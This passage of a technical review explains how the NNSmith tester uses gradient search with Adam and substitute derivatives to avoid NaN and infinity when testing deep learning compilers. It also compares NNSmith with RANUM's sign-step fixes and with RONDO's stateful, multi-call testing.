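A system test is stronger evidence than a unit test, but the situation it tests is still unusual. The failure is certain only if the training data consists of that one example or copies of it and training stops after one step. Li and colleagues also examined 53 of the defects in their original projects and judged that 13 needed no fix, some because the weights never change and others because the divisor is very unlikely to come close enough to zero.

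### Why compiler tests must avoid NaN

In *NNSMITH*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2023) use gradients to avoid numerical failures rather than find them, and name GRIST as their inspiration. Their tool generates random networks by connecting operators, compiles each one, and compares its output with PyTorch's. With PyTorch's default random weights, 56.8% of the generated networks with 20 operators produced NaN or infinity somewhere in the network.

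Numerical failures in a network can hide a compiler bug. For example, if a compiler handles two layers wrongly but the next operator raises their output to a huge power, the correct and miscompiled programs both return infinity, and the wrong values never show. NaN can also cause false alarms, because two correct implementations may treat it differently. Testers need to check intermediate outputs as well as the final one, because an operator that returns the position of the largest value can turn NaN into an ordinary number.

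NNSmith avoids numerical failures by changing the numbers that go into the network. A tester could instead make the operators safe, for example by replacing x/y with x/(|y| + κ). But this changes the network, and the test could then miss compiler bugs that appear only with particular combinations of operators.

### NNSmith's search

For each operator that can fail, NNSmith has one or more conditions on the operator's input. It turns each condition into a loss that is positive when some value breaks the condition:

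| Operator | Condition | Loss, summed over all values |
|---|---|---|
| arcsin(x) | \|x\| ≤ 1 | max(\|x\| − 1, 0) |
| log(x) | x > 0 | max(−x + 10⁻¹⁰, 0) |
| x^y | x > 0 | max(−x + 10⁻¹⁰, 0) |
| x^y | y · log(x) ≤ 40 | max(y · log(x) − 40, 0) |

The last condition keeps x^y below e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. It uses the logarithm because a loss containing x^y could itself become infinite.

The search then works as follows:

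1. Fill the inputs and weights with random numbers.
2. Run the operators in order and stop at the first one that produces NaN or infinity. If none does, the search has succeeded.
3. Take the first positive loss for that operator.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to all the inputs and weights, and change them by one Adam step.
5. If the gradient was zero and nothing changed, start again from new random numbers. If any input or weight has itself become NaN or infinite, replace it with a random number.
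6. Return to step 2, unless the time has run out.

Suppose that the network is just log(x) and the random start is x = −2. The loss is then 2 (plus 10⁻¹⁰) and its derivative is −1. NNSmith's initial learning rate is 0.5. Since the derivative stays at −1, each Adam step raises x by 0.5:

| Step | x | Loss | log(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −2.0 | 2.0 | NaN |
| 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | NaN |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.0 | NaN |
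| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | NaN |
| 4 | 0 | 10⁻¹⁰ | −infinity |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.693 |

The fourth step shows why the loss includes 10⁻¹⁰. Without it, the loss would be zero at x = 0, so the search would find no broken condition to fix, even though the logarithm still fails.

A search for a defect would move x in the opposite direction. From x = 2, four steps of −0.5 would bring x to 0 and trigger the failure.

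### Losses of different sizes

Liu and colleagues chose Adam because the losses can differ by orders of magnitude between operators. In the example above, plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.5 would work just as well, because the derivative has size 1. Now suppose the network multiplies its input z by a constant before taking the logarithm, and z starts at −2.

With log(0.01z), the derivative of the loss is −0.01. Each gradient step raises z by 0.005, so the search takes 401 steps. With log(1000z), the derivative is −1,000 and the first step takes z to 498. The logarithm is now valid, but if the network also computes exp(z), the result is infinite. Adam takes five steps of 0.5 in both cases, because it divides each gradient by the typical size of recent gradients.

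This works only while the search keeps the same loss. Suppose one operator gives an input a derivative of 1,000 for ten steps, and the next failing operator gives it a derivative of −1. With the usual decay rates, Adam's momentum would keep moving the input in the old direction for about 60 more steps, and by then the steps would be tiny.

Liu and colleagues therefore reset the learning rate whenever the search switches to another loss. Adam's nominal learning rate never changes, so the reset presumably clears its running averages. The first step after such a reset is a sign step, as in I-FGSM. If the search switches losses at every step, every step is a sign step.

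They therefore have a good argument against raw gradients but not against I-FGSM, whose steps, like Adam's, do not depend on the size of the loss. They did not compare Adam with any other optimiser.

Li and colleagues compared two update rules on a related problem in which scale also matters. Besides confirming defects, RANUM suggests limits on the inputs or weights to fix them. It adjusts the centre of each permitted interval using only the sign of the gradient, with a step that is usually a tenth of the centre's current value. Li and colleagues point out that the derivative of log(x) at x = 10¹⁰ is 10⁻¹⁰, so a plain gradient step there would be negligible.

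| Where RANUM may set limits | Fixes found with sign steps, of 79 | Fixes found with gradient descent, of 79 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and weights | 79 | 57 |
| Weights only | 72 | 43 |
| Inputs only | 37 | 29 |

Unlike gradient descent, the winning rule ignores the gradient's size and scales each step to the current value. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences, and it doesn't include Adam.

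### Substitute derivatives

Adam cannot enlarge a gradient that is exactly zero. Suppose the network computes log(ReLU(z)) and z is −2. ReLU returns 0, so the logarithm fails. The derivative of the loss with respect to ReLU's output is −1, but ReLU's derivative at −2 is 0, so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to z is −1 × 0 = 0. This gives no direction in which to move z, and the search has to start again from new random numbers.

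NNSmith instead uses a small constant as ReLU's derivative for negative inputs. The constant is positive because ReLU never decreases. Rounding operators also need a substitute derivative because they are flat between whole numbers. At points where an operator has no derivative, NNSmith uses the nearest one to the left. The operators still compute their true outputs, so a wrong substitute can slow the search but can't make a failing network look valid.

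With a substitute derivative of 0.01, the derivative for z becomes −0.01. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 would again need 401 steps. Adam moves z by the full 0.5 each time and needs five steps. A substitute derivative mainly supplies a direction, so it works best with a rule that doesn't scale its steps by the derivative's size.

### How well the search works

Liu and colleagues tested the search on three groups of 512 random networks, with 10, 20 and 30 operators. Every network contained at least one operator that could fail. The baseline drew random values between 1 and 9, the range that worked best among those they tried. Each method had between 8 and 64 milliseconds per network and started from the same values.

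The gradient search found valid values for 1.16 to 1.34 times as many networks as random sampling, and the gains were greater on larger networks. On networks with 10 operators, it found valid values for 98% of them in an average of 3.5 milliseconds, while generating such a network took 83 milliseconds. Without substitute derivatives, the search consistently succeeded less often and took longer.

Most failures were unavoidable, because some random networks have no valid input. A network that computes log(−|x|), for example, fails for every x. Less than 1% of the time, repairing one operator broke another and sent the search back and forth, a problem Liu and colleagues had worried about.

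NNSmith found 72 new bugs in three compilers and in PyTorch's export code, and developers had confirmed 58 of them when the paper appeared. The gradient search probably contributed only a small part of this result, because 55 of the bugs were crashes, which a tester can usually see whatever the numbers are. Valid values mattered mainly for the other 17, where the programs returned different results.

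False alarms can still occur when inputs avoid NaN. For example, one program may round a probability up to 1 while another leaves it just below 1. If both then round down to an integer, the results are 1 and 0, even though both programs may be correct within the limits of their arithmetic.

### Compiler tests without gradient search

A more recent tester doesn't use the gradient search. In *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers*, Ge, Qian and colleagues (2026) look for bugs that appear only after several calls. Compilers save the code they produce and reuse it, sometimes when they shouldn't. In one PyTorch bug, a function that adds 6 and 3 returned 9, which is correct. A second function that multiplies them also returned 9 instead of 18, because the compiler had reused the code for addition.

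Their tool, RONDO, therefore searches over sequences of calls. It changes a sequence at random, for instance by altering an input's shape, updating a weight or repeating an earlier call, and favours sequences that cause rarely seen compiler behaviour. When it needs an input that meets a particular compiler condition, it uses a constraint solver. Gradients are of little use in this search because a small step cannot change the order of calls or the shape of an input. RONDO computes gradients only as results to check.

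RONDO also handles NaN differently than NNSmith does. One of its changes deliberately inserts NaN or infinity, and the comparison checks that NaN appears in the same places and that infinities have the same sign. This could bring back the false alarms that Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid, but 99.26% of the alarms from RONDO's checks were genuine. RONDO tests 24 common types of network, which probably produce NaN by accident less often than NNSmith's random networks.

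RONDO found 117 bugs in four frameworks, and 35 of the bugs depended on earlier calls. After 600 tests each, RONDO had executed 14.94% of the measured lines in PyTorch's compiler code, and Ge and colleagues' adaptation of NNSmith had executed 14.12%. On their measure of behaviour across calls, RONDO scored 0.242 and NNSmith scored 0, as expected, because NNSmith tests one call at a time. These comparisons don't show whether adding a gradient search to RONDO would help.

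Ge and colleagues also review more than a dozen other compiler testers, including some that use language models to write test programs. They mention gradient search only for NNSmith, but their descriptions are short and could easily omit it for other testers.
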